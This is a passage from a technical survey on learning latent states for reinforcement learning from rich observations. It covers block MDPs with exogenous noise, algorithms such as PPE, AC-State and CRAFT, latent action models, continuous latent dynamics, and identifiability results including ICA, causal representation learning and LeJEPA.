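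To plan with a known model, Dobson and colleagues need only a decoder that is right with some fixed probability $p$ in every state. In a perturbed block MDP, $p$ is at least $1-\rho$. The agent never knows when the decoder is right, but the decoder is very likely to have been right at least once in the last few steps. If $p = 1/2$, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is about one in a thousand. If the agent knew when the decoder was last right, it could compute its exact belief from that point, so the planner keeps a probability for each time this could have happened. For fixed $p$, the running time is quasipolynomial, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Given the model, a designer can compute the best $p$ in polynomial time, so the assumption is easy to check.

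### When the camera can't see the danger

Beliefs help only if the agent knows which quantities it is uncertain about. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied what happens when a latent world model leaves out a quantity that matters for safety. A latent world model consists of an encoder that turns observations into vectors and learned dynamics that predict the next vector.

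In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The robot's ordinary policy left the pan where it was, and a safety filter was supposed to take over and lift it in time. The robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when the filter was trained on colour images alone, but lifted it every time when the filter also used an infrared camera.

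Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while infrared images remove 80%. Ordinary accuracy made the difference look much smaller, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared. When accuracy was calculated separately for safe and unsafe moments and then averaged, colour images scored 63%, where guessing would score 50%. According to the paper's description of its data split, these figures come from only four test trajectories, but the robot trials also favoured infrared.

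The second experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera can record a spill, but it can't show beforehand whether there is anything to spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned spills a probability below 20% for more than half of the short action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. Stacking more frames wouldn't solve the problem if none of them contained evidence of what was in the bottle.

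Kim and colleagues tried to make the robots safer without extra sensors at run time. For the wax, they trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from colour images. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though the encoded images contained no more information about overheating than before. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't detect when the wax was close to the limit. Its filter therefore intervened earlier on average, and at much more variable temperatures, than the filter with infrared input.

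For the rice, they used 50 recorded spills to set a stricter threshold for intervention, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. In new trials, the robot spilled rice from a full bottle 14% of the time, with or without the touch sensor. But relying on colour alone made the filter block more harmless pours. When the bottle was empty, the colour-only filter allowed the motion in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with the touch sensor.

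## How far do the guarantees extend beyond a small set of latent states?

In a block MDP, the latent state must include anything in the image that carries over from one step to the next. The number of states therefore becomes enormous when there is a television in the background, when a scene contains many movable objects, or when positions vary continuously. Researchers have extended the guarantees to all these cases, but each extension requires a new assumption.

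### A television in the background

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, define the exogenous block MDP. Its latent state has an endogenous part $s$, which the agent can influence, and an exogenous part $\xi$, which changes regardless of what the agent does:

$$T(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\;T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

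The initial states of the two parts are also independent, and each observation determines both parts. The aim is a bound that depends on $S$, now the number of endogenous states, but not on the number of exogenous states.

HOMER, which learns to tell real transitions from mismatched imposters, doesn't achieve this. Take the earlier example with states $u$, $v$, $y$ and $z$, and add a television that picks one of 100 channels at random at the start of each episode and stays on it. In a real transition, both images show the same channel. In an imposter, they match only once in 100 times. The best predictions after action 1 in $u$ then change as follows:

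| Next observation | No television | Same channel | Different channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| from $y$ | 0.64 | 0.994 | 0 |
| from $z$ | 0.17 | 0.952 | 0 |

The classifier now gets most of its accuracy from comparing channels. To make the best predictions, HOMER needs a class for every combination of state and channel, which makes 200 classes instead of two. With ten independent televisions, it would need $2 \times 10^{20}$ classes.

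OLIVE can also fail. Efroni and colleagues construct an environment with two endogenous states per level in which OLIVE may have to eliminate a separate candidate for each exogenous state. Predicting the action between consecutive observations filters out the television, but it can also merge two endogenous states with no common predecessor, even when all transitions are deterministic.

### Predictive Path Elimination

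Efroni and colleagues' own algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), uses whole action sequences as labels, much like the simplified version of PCID for deterministic transitions. At each level, it does the following:

1. PPE takes the sequences it kept for the previous level, one for each state it found there, and extends each of them with every action.
2. The agent repeatedly picks one of the extended sequences at random and plays it.
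3. A classifier learns to predict which sequence the agent played from the final observation alone.
4. PPE compares the sequences in pairs. If the classifier gives two of them nearly the same probability on every observation, PPE concludes that they lead to the same state and drops one.

The television has no effect on the classifier because the agent commits to its actions before seeing anything. For a sequence $v$ and an observation $x$ from $(s,\xi)$,

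$$P(x \mid v) = q(x \mid s,\xi)\,P(s \mid v)\,P(\xi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(v \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid v)}{\sum_{v'} P(s \mid v')}.$$

Both the emission probability and $P(\xi)$ cancel. Suppose two sequences lead to $y$ and a third leads to $z$. The best predictor assigns the three sequences probabilities $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ for any image from $y$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ for any image from $z$, whatever is on television. The first two sequences always get the same probability. The probabilities of the first and third differ by 1/2 on the two thirds of images that come from $y$ and by 1 on the rest, which averages 2/3. With $n$ sequences and deterministic transitions, the average difference is $2/n$ for sequences that lead to different states and zero otherwise. PPE sets its threshold between these values, at $5/(8n)$.

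The number of episodes is on the order of $S^2A^2H\log|\mathcal{F}|$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate classifiers. This matches PCID's bound for deterministic transitions, so the exogenous noise doesn't increase the bound here.

In exchange, the theorem requires endogenous transitions to be almost deterministic. An action may miss its usual destination with probability at most $1/(8SH)$. For a lock with 20 levels, this is about 0.2%, even if $S$ counts only the three states at one level. In the stochastic lock from Du and colleagues' experiments, actions miss their usual destination 10% of the time.

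A policy that chose actions based on observations could recover from such slips, but its actions could also depend on the television. If the agent turned left whenever the news was on, the news would become evidence of where the agent is, and $P(\xi)$ would no longer cancel.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a deterministic lock with ten actions and background bits that each flipped with probability 0.1 per step. PPE solved it at every horizon they tried, up to 40, while HOMER failed to solve it within 500,000 episodes even at horizon five. In a grid world with coloured ellipses drifting over the image, PPE made no harmful mergers after 200,000 episodes per time step. It still kept a few dozen redundant sequences after 500,000, which wastes data but doesn't make it miss any states.

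### Other multi-step inverse methods

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb et al., 2022) proposes AC-State, a method that applies multi-step inverse prediction to one long trajectory. AC-State uses the encoded observations at both ends of a path to predict the first action, and it chooses the encoder with the fewest states among those that predict best. The paper originally claimed that paths of up to $D$ steps are enough, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two endogenous states.

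Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in this claim. In one of their examples, $D$ is 3, but the only choice that determines which of two states the agent ends up in comes four steps earlier, so AC-State merges the two states. They prove that if any finite number of steps is enough, then $2D^2 + D$ steps are enough (21 for $D = 3$ and 210 for $D = 10$), and that the quadratic growth is unavoidable.

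If the dynamics are periodic, no number of steps guarantees that AC-State recovers the latent states. From a given square, a robot that moves one square at a time on a chessboard can reach only one colour after a given number of steps. The predictor therefore never has to distinguish a black destination from a white one, and AC-State may merge them. Levine and colleagues' fix, ACDF, also predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the action, which exposes such mergers. But its guarantee assumes unlimited data.

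*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) introduced STEEL, an algorithm with a finite bound for a single trajectory. The agent repeats a sequence of actions. Because endogenous transitions are deterministic, it eventually enters a fixed cycle of states, so it can return to the same state without a reset. It then waits between samples until the television's earlier picture has little influence on the current one. The bound is polynomial in $S$ and grows at most linearly with this waiting time. The user must supply an upper limit on the waiting time, and no such limit exists for a television that never changes channel. STEEL does allow the agent to switch the television off, which PPE's model excludes because it requires every observation to reveal $\xi$.

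PPE, ACDF and STEEL rely on deterministic or nearly deterministic endogenous transitions. Levine and colleagues point to a 2024 algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues that allows random transitions, but only if the agent can reset to any observation it has seen.

### Learning from video without actions

Inverse prediction requires the agent's actions, which most videos don't record. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a learner can train a decoder on video alone, freeze it, and then learn tasks from few episodes of its own.

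In ordinary block MDPs, a decoder can be learned from videos, either by predicting later frames or by learning to tell real pairs of frames from mismatched ones. Every reachable state must appear often enough in the videos, whoever is acting in them must ignore the noise, and different latent states must lead to measurably different futures. The size of the decoder class affects how many videos are needed, but not how many episodes the agent needs afterward. The bound on the number of videos is as loose as the earlier bounds. With ten states, 20 steps, each state in at least 1% of videos, a margin of 0.5 and a log class size of 1,000, it is about $10^{26}$ videos for 90% accuracy.

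Exogenous noise can make the task impossible. Suppose each frame shows a grid of identical mazes with a person moving in each, and the agent will control only one of these people. The video doesn't show which one, so the decoder has to record the position in every maze. Misra and colleagues prove that for a loss of $\varepsilon$ or less, a frozen decoder may need more than $2^{1/(4\varepsilon)-1}$ outputs, or about 17 million for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however many videos it is trained on. With action labels, the same environments are easy. The result depends on the agent seeing the world only through the frozen decoder, so it doesn't rule out training the decoder on video first and correcting it later.

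In experiments on a grid world and two shooting games, ten coloured diamonds moved across the images. The method that learned to tell real pairs of frames from mismatched ones failed completely, probably because the diamonds' motion was enough to tell them apart. The method that predicted later frames degraded more gradually, and a method trained with action labels continued to work.

Videos of two people can make up for the missing labels. If one person turns left 80% of the time and the other only 20%, a pair of frames showing a left turn is four times as likely to come from the first person, while a pair showing a change in the weather is equally likely to come from either. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) uses this idea in an algorithm called CRAFT, which estimates the odds that each pair of frames came from one agent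 rather than the other and groups the pairs by these odds.

CRAFT's bound is polynomial and doesn't depend on the number of exogenous states, provided that transitions are deterministic, the two agents behave differently in every state, and both agents ignore the exogenous noise. A driver who brakes for pedestrians breaks the last assumption if pedestrians are treated as noise, but in that case they are probably worth representing in the latent state. In a test where only one of the 128 bits in each observation was the controllable state, CRAFT's decoders were 86% accurate with 500 trajectories per agent and over 99.9% accurate with 5,000.

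### Latent actions

Many practical systems try to infer the missing actions. A latent action model compresses two consecutive frames into a short code, then reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code is meant to describe the action.

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) shows that a linear latent action model amounts to principal component analysis on a mixture of controllable changes and exogenous noise. It keeps the directions in which that mixture varies most. If a television in the background changes more pixels than a robot's arm does, the learned code will mostly describe the television.

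In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to exogenous block MDPs. They prove that if the background varies in every direction of the observation space, no optimal linear model has a code that is independent of the next background. This is because the model has to reconstruct the next background and can get information about it only from the code.

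They also looked for this leak in LAPA, a nonlinear model trained on robot videos. For each video they had an edited copy in which a different robot performed the same action. They computed the code from an original first frame and an edited second frame, then used the model to continue the original video with that code. The output resembled the edited frame. Its similarity to the true next frame was 7.3 decibels below the level of normal reconstruction, while its similarity to the edited frame was only 1.9 decibels below that level.

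Lee and colleagues explain why several existing remedies help. These include using image encoders that are less sensitive to the background and training the code to predict real actions or optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel). The proofs cover only linear models, but the remedies also worked in experiments with nonlinear models.

Some positive results assume unlimited data. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video in which a television changes channel. The television might be broken, or someone might be using a remote control, and one viewer's video isn't enough to tell which. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the television only through the remote, their choices must explain the difference. Schur proves that such differences determine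 the actions and their effects up to relabelling if there are at least as many viewers as actions, the viewers' habits are diverse enough, and the actions have sufficiently distinct effects. The learner must also know who is watching and how many actions there are.

The result in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) requires only one demonstrator, but assumes that the current frame and the action fully determine the next frame. This rules out scenes with, for example, a television showing unpredictable programmes. The demonstrator must also vary its actions, because if they were fully predictable, a model could predict the next frame without using the code.

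### States made of many factors

A panel of 20 switches has $2^{20}$, or about a million, states, so a bound that is polynomial in $S$ is of little use. The algorithm FactoRL, from a 2021 paper by Misra, Liu and colleagues, uses the fact that each switch may depend on only a few others. If each depends on two, the whole panel can be described by 20 tables with four rows per action, for a total of 80 rows per action instead of about a million.

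FactoRL must find the factors as well as their values. It assumes that each factor controls its own part of the observation, and uses contrastive tests similar to HOMER's to work out which parts belong together. The number of episodes it needs grows polynomially with the number of factors instead of the number of combined states, as long as each factor depends on at most a fixed number of factors. Images in which one object hides another don't fit this model well, because the same pixels depend on both objects.

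ExoRL, which Levine and colleagues describe in the STEEL paper, does not require near-determinism but makes a stronger assumption about observations. Each observation arrives already split into $d$ factors, and the learner only has to find the $k$ factors that the agent controls. The bound is polynomial in $2^k$ but only logarithmic in $d$, so adding a factor the agent controls increases it much more than adding an irrelevant one.

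### Continuous states

A robot arm has infinitely many positions, but nearby positions usually behave alike. Song, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics*, turn this into a framework called RichCLD. The observation still determines the latent state, and the true decoder is still in $\Phi$, but states and actions are now points in a space with a notion of distance. The new assumption is that nearby state-action pairs have similar rewards and similar distributions over next states:

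$$\|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\|_{\mathrm{TV}} \le D\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A smooth motion with Gaussian noise satisfies the condition. The same motion without noise generally doesn't, because two nearby states usually move to different points, and distributions concentrated on different points have total variation distance 1, however close the points are. RichCLD therefore needs noise in the transitions, whereas PPE needs the transitions to be nearly deterministic.

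Under this assumption, Song and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes that depends on $\log|\Phi|$ and not on the number of observations. For accuracy $\varepsilon$, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-(2d_{SA}+d_A+2)}$, where $d_A$ is the dimension of the action space and $d_{SA}$ is the dimension of states and actions together. For a two-dimensional position and a one-dimensional action, the exponent is 9, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 512. If the agent could see the position, the best possible exponent would be 5 and the factor would be 32. Nobody knows whether hidden states make learning this much harder or whether the analysis is loose.

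The algorithm behind this bound isn't computationally efficient, so Song and colleagues also designed a representation learning objective, BCRL.C, and combined it with exploration in an efficient algorithm called CRIEE. The objective is a contest like BRIEE's:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{f}\ \min_{g\ \text{smooth}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(\phi(x),a) - \mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid x,a]\big)^2\Big].$$

BRIEE predicts the average of $f$ with a lookup table, which can assign any value to each decoded state. BCRL.C requires the predictor's output to change only gradually with the decoded state, so observations that the decoder places close together must have similar futures.

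When the agent can see the state, a weaker kind of smoothness is enough for efficient learning, in which only the value of acting optimally has to change gradually from state to state. This is not enough with rich observations, where Song and colleagues prove that the number of episodes may grow in proportion to the smallest of $|\Phi|$, the square root of the number of observations, and an exponential in $H$. The proof for smooth transitions compares candidate decoders using the fact that one step of backward planning from any bounded function gives a smooth function of the true state. Smooth optimal values guarantee this only for the optimal policy, which the learner doesn't have yet. It remains open whether efficient learning is possible under an intermediate condition, in which nearby states have next states that are close in distance.

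### When a learnable process stops being learnable

In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) asked whether every class of latent processes that is easy to learn when the states are visible is also easy to learn from rich observations, given a decoder class $\Phi$ that contains the true decoder. They call a class statistically modular if the number of episodes this takes is polynomial in $\log|\Phi|$ and the number needed when the states are visible. Most of the classes they examined are not statistically modular.

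Their counterexample has $N$ binary trees with $N$ leaves each. An episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the agent earns a reward only if it walks to the leaf whose number matches the tree's number. If the agent can see the tree's number, it doesn't need to learn anything, since the rules are known. But if every tree number in the observations is shifted by the same unknown amount, there are $N$ possible shifts and so $N$ candidate decoders. With about a million trees, $\log|\Phi|$ is only 14 and an episode takes about 20 steps. All the trees look alike, so watching transitions reveals nothing about the shift. Each walk to a leaf tests only one candidate, so the agent needs about half a million episodes on average.

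This doesn't contradict the guarantees for block MDPs, because the trees contain far more than a million latent states and those guarantees allow the number of samples to grow with $S$. The example shows that knowing the latent dynamics doesn't remove the need for few states. It also depends on randomness. If the known process were fully deterministic, including its starting state, the agent could play the best action sequence without decoding anything, and Amortila and colleagues confirm that the class of such processes is modular.

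Assumptions about values tend to fail the test, including low Bellman rank, the measure behind OLIVE. The learner needs a good representation to exploit structure in the values, but that structure is too weak to help it find one. Assumptions about transitions do better. Ordinary small state spaces pass, as do low-rank MDPs, whose transition probabilities form a low-rank matrix.

The most general positive condition they identify is pushforward coverability, which requires a single distribution over next states such that no transition makes any next state more than $C$ times as likely as that distribution does. With a suitable class of latent models, learning is then possible with an amount of data that depends on $C$. For $S$ latent states, $C$ is at most $S$. In the tree example, the first step alone can lead to $2N$ different nodes, each reached with certainty from some root and action,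 so $C$ is at least $2N$ and the guarantee is useless, as expected.

Extra information during training also helps. When the environment reveals the latent states after each training episode, as a simulator might, a method by Amortila and colleagues converts any efficient algorithm for visible states into one that acts on observations alone after training. They prove a similar result without revealed states, but the learner then needs function classes rich enough to learn a latent model that predicts its own next state.

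## When do the data determine the latent state at all?

The guarantees so far limit how much data a learner needs. When the latent state consists of variables such as positions or temperatures, there may be a more basic obstacle, because several latent descriptions can fit even unlimited data equally well. A model is identifiable if this can't happen. Formally, two parameter settings that give the same distribution over observations must be equal:

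$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is positive. Heads comes up 84% of the time whether the mean and standard deviation are both 1 or both 2, so we can't distinguish the two settings however many flips we observe.

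### Degrees of identifiability

The same thing can happen with images. Suppose a scene contains a cup and a knife, whose positions along a table, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent standard normal variables. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. A renderer could convert them back to positions, draw the scene and produce exactly the same images, so we can't tell from the images which pair is the real one.

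Theorists therefore ask that the learned latent variables $\hat z$ match the true ones, $z$, up to some class of transformations.

| Recovery up to | Relation between learned and true | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | One-to-one match between finite sets of states | The names of the states |
| Signed permutation | Each learned variable is plus or minus one true variable | Order and signs |
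| Rescaling of single variables | Each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable | Order and scales |
| Rotation | $\hat z = Qz$, where $Q$ preserves distances | The directions of the true variables |
| Linear map | $\hat z = Lz$, where $L$ is invertible | The directions, and how much $L$ stretches them |

(Rotations here include reflections.) Some ambiguity is unavoidable. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that RGB and HSV values describe the same colours in two ways and produce identical images.

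### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) models observations as mixtures of independent latent variables, called sources. If the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable up to order and scale, but Gaussian sources are not, because they can be rotated and remain independent.

In nonlinear ICA, the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, and independence no longer identifies the sources, whatever their distribution. A construction Darmois published in 1952 shows why. Suppose the cup and knife positions, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner observes $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$. The construction uses $x_1$ as the first "source" and the rank of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$ as the second, where the rank is the share of those cases with a smaller $x_2$.

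When $x_1 = 0.5$, the knife is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a knife at 0.3 has rank 0.6. When $x_1 = 1.5$, the knife is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so a knife at 0.8 also has rank 0.6. The rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so it is independent of $x_1$. If we also replace $x_1$ by its own rank, both false sources are uniform, like the true ones. They are independent and determine the observation, but the first is a function of the sum of the cup and knife positions.

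Assuming that the mixing is linear would rule out this solution. Without that assumption, there are many false solutions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that reordering the observed variables gives a different one. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes another construction, which mixes the sources without changing their joint distribution. With two standard normal sources, for example, we can rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin.

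### Time and auxiliary variables

These constructions assume that the samples are independent snapshots. Data with more structure can rule out the false sources.

Suppose the cup stays still for long periods while the knife keeps moving. Any function of the cup's position also stays constant during those periods, but the sum of the two positions changes whenever the knife moves. More generally, the cup's current position should be independent of where the knife was a second ago, and false sources tend to fail such tests. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that sources are identifiable, up to their order and a monotonic rescaling of each, if they have enough dependence over time and their distributions are far enough from Gaussian.

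An auxiliary variable is something else the learner observes that changes how the sources are distributed, such as which person or country a sample came from. Call each of its values an environment, and suppose source $i$ has log-density $b_i(s_i) + \lambda_{e,i}\,q_i(s_i)$ in environment $e$, where only $\lambda_{e,i}$ depends on the environment. The log-density of an observation is then

$$\log p_e(x) = \sum_i \big[b_i(s_i) + \lambda_{e,i}\,q_i(s_i)\big] + \log|\det J(x)|,$$

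where $J$ is the derivative matrix of the function that recovers the sources from $x$. The last term depends on the unknown mixing, but it is the same in every environment. Subtracting the equation for environment 0 removes it, along with the $b_i$:

$$\log p_e(x) - \log p_0(x) = \sum_i (\lambda_{e,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\,q_i(s_i).$$

Any two models that fit the data must agree on the left-hand side. If there are more environments than sources and the environments vary enough, these equations determine the $q_i(s_i)$ up to a linear map. Linear ICA can then separate them if the sources are also independent when the environments are pooled.

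The learner recovers $q_i(s_i)$, which may contain less information than $s_i$. If the environments differ only in the variance of a Gaussian source with mean zero, $q_i(s_i)$ is the square of $s_i$. The recovered value then determines how far the cup is from the centre of the table, but not which side it is on.

### Causal representation learning

Latent variables often affect one another, so they needn't be independent. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's aim as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. The learner has to recover both the variables and a graph of which ones affect which.

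Suppose the temperature of a hotplate, $V_1$, affects the temperature of some wax, $V_2 = V_1 + U$, where $U$ is an independent disturbance. Infrared images that determine $V_1$ and $V_2$ also determine $V_1$ and $U$. The second pair describes the images equally well, but neither variable affects the other. For reasons like this, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that a single dataset of independent samples can't identify causal variables.

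Data from interventions can determine the latent state. An intervention is perfect if it cuts a variable off from its causes, as when a separate thermostat controls the wax's temperature. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to identify the graph and the variables, up to order and rescaling, except in finely tuned cases. With more variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each. The learner doesn't have to know which variable an intervention changed. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove identifiability from pairs of observations made before and after random, unknown interventions.

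Few results cover limited data, even for linear models. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove finite-sample guarantees for a linear model and reduce the number of environments needed by allowing interventions on many variables at once. For every pair of variables, one environment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. With 1,000 variables, 13 well-chosen environments satisfy this condition, whereas with single-variable interventions the number needed would grow in proportion to the number of variables.

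### Where the block MDP fits

A block MDP is a much easier case. A finite set of states has no directions or scales, so a learner that separates the states can be wrong only about their labels. In Du and colleagues' guarantee for PCID, the labels may differ from level to level. Decodability plays the role that invertible mixing plays in ICA. Actions serve as interventions, because the agent chooses them and knows what it chose. They are far from perfect interventions, since the next state still depends on the current one, but they are enough to separate any two states unless those states are kinematically inseparable.

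Block MDP theorems and identifiability theorems also differ in what they take for granted:

| | Block MDP theorems | Typical identifiability theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state | One of finitely many | Several continuous variables |
| Amount of data | A finite number of episodes | Unlimited |
| Source of the data | The algorithm explores to collect it | A given distribution |
| Training | An oracle with small error | The global optimum |
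| Result | Approximate, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Exact, up to a stated transformation |

According to Reizinger and colleagues, identifiability theory has almost no finite-sample analysis and doesn't consider whether training converges. A designer therefore can't use its theorems to decide how many images to collect. But when identifiability fails, more of the same data won't help. The theorems' assumptions may also not match practice. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that none of the trained models they tested faithfully modelled its environment, and they suggest this mismatch as one reason.

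### LeJEPA and the Gaussian

Several theorems from 2026 apply identifiability theory to latent world models. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as nearby video frames. Training pulls the two encoded vectors in each pair together. It also pushes the distribution of all encoded vectors towards a standard normal, which prevents the encoder from mapping every observation to the same vector.

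The main theorem assumes $d$ independent standard normal latent variables that change as

$$z' = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\eta,$$

where $r$ is between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is fresh standard normal noise. An unknown nonlinear function turns $z$ into the observation. Among encoders whose output $\hat z$ is exactly standard normal,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat z' - \hat z\|^2 \ge 2(1-r)\,d,$$

and equality holds only when $\hat z = Qz$ for some rotation $Q$.

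The proof uses the Hermite polynomials to split each learned variable into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. A linear function of $z$ has correlation $r$ between the two observations, a quadratic one $r^2$ and a cubic one $r^3$. With $r = 0.9$, a purely linear variable contributes 0.2 to the loss. A variable with 10% of its variance in the quadratic part and the rest in the linear part has correlation $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.891$ and contributes 0.218. Any nonlinear distortion therefore increases the loss.

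The excess loss also limits the error when training stops short of the optimum. If the excess is $e$ and the learned variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, then for some rotation $Q$

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat z - Qz\|^2 \le D + D^2, \qquad D = \frac{e}{2r(1-r)}.$$

In the example, $e = 0.018$ and $D = 0.1$, which is exactly the quadratic share of the variance.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose the latent variables are independent and stationary, with additive noise, and the learned variables only have to be uncorrelated with variance 1. If every optimal encoder is linear in $z$, then $z$ must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a latent variable is still monotonic but nonlinear. For a robot that wanders at random along a corridor, this function is a cosine of the robot's position, so moving by a tenth of the corridor's length changes the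 learned variable about six times as much in the middle as at a wall.

This is consistent with linear ICA, where Gaussian sources are the ones that the learner can't separate. LeJEPA doesn't separate them either, since it recovers them only up to a rotation.

The Gaussian assumption also restricts how the agent can move. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process, a linear function of the angles explained 95% of the variance in the learned variables at $r = 0.99$. With trajectories from a reinforcement learning policy, it never explained more than about 50%. Those trajectories violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the non-Gaussian distribution.

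### Two margins when actions matter

LeJEPA's theorem does not include actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds them, assuming linear dynamics, $z' = Fz + Ba + \text{noise}$, jointly Gaussian states and actions, and an invertible observation function. The encoder's output must again be standard normal, and a predictor receives the encoded state and the action.

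One margin concerns the representation. Let $R$ be the covariance of $Fz + Ba$, the predictable part of the next state, and let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be its smallest and largest eigenvalues. The margin is

$$m_{\text{rep}} = \lambda_{\min} - \lambda_{\max}^2.$$

The margin is the predictability of the least predictable latent direction minus that of the most predictable nonlinear feature. If the cup's next position is 90% predictable, a quadratic function of it is 81% predictable, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the knife's next position is 85% predictable, the margin is $0.85 - 0.81 = 0.04$. If the knife's is only 70% predictable, the margin is negative, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the encoder will represent the knife. In experiments, errors changed smoothly as the margin passed zero, so a positive margin, though sufficient, may not be necessary.

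The other margin, $m_{\text{act}}$, measures how much the action still varies once the state is known. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the conditional covariance of $a$ given $z$. Suppose the true dynamics are $z' = 0.5z + 0.3a + \text{noise}$, but the data come from a policy that always chooses $a = z$. Then $z'$ averages $0.8z$ in the data, so a model with $z' = 0.8z + \text{noise}$, in which actions have no effect, fits them perfectly.

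If both margins are positive, every global optimum recovers the state and the average effect of every action, up to one common rotation. But when training is imperfect, a small action margin can amplify the error. Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose excess squared error is $e$ on the training data and $e/m_{\text{act}}$ on a wider range of actions. If the policy adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to an otherwise fixed choice, the second error is 100 times the first. This predictor is only one example, and others may do worse.

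PCID avoids the problem by choosing an action at random at the end of each exploration run. A model trained on recordings of a careful driver lacks this protection, because the recordings may never show what happens when the driver doesn't brake.

### Separating individual variables

If the state is known only up to a rotation, a single learned variable may mix the positions of the cup and the knife, which makes it harder for a robot to slide the cup to the left without moving the knife. No statistic of the learned variables can reveal the mixing, because a standard normal distribution remains standard normal when rotated. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses how each variable affects the observations.

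The footprint of a latent variable is the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that it ever affects. Suppose the cup's position affects regions 1 and 2 of an image, and the knife's position affects regions 2 and 3, which makes four links between latent variables and regions. If the latent variables were instead the sum and difference of the two positions, each would affect all three regions, which makes six links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this rotation recovers every variable up to order and sign if no two footprints are the same and effects don't cancel exactly. In practice, DSReg estimates the effects with local linear regressions and minimizes the sum of their absolute values.

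Footprints may overlap, and one may even contain another. A lamp that affects every pixel is allowed, although an earlier sparsity condition from *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) excludes it. But if two footprints are identical, the links can't separate the variables. This is a serious restriction for raw images. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, both affect every pixel at some point, so their footprints are the same. DSReg would then need some other description of the image, and its experiments allow preprocessing chosen in advance. On two benchmarks with encoders trained from pixels, DSReg matched a method that used the true variables to choose the rotation. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

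### Which degree does a safety property need?

Relabelling states doesn't harm a safety property that is just a list of forbidden states, but someone still has to find out which learned states are on the list. With an accurate decoder, one labelled image per state is enough, or at most 60 images for the 20-level combination lock. This method can't label a state the agent has never visited.

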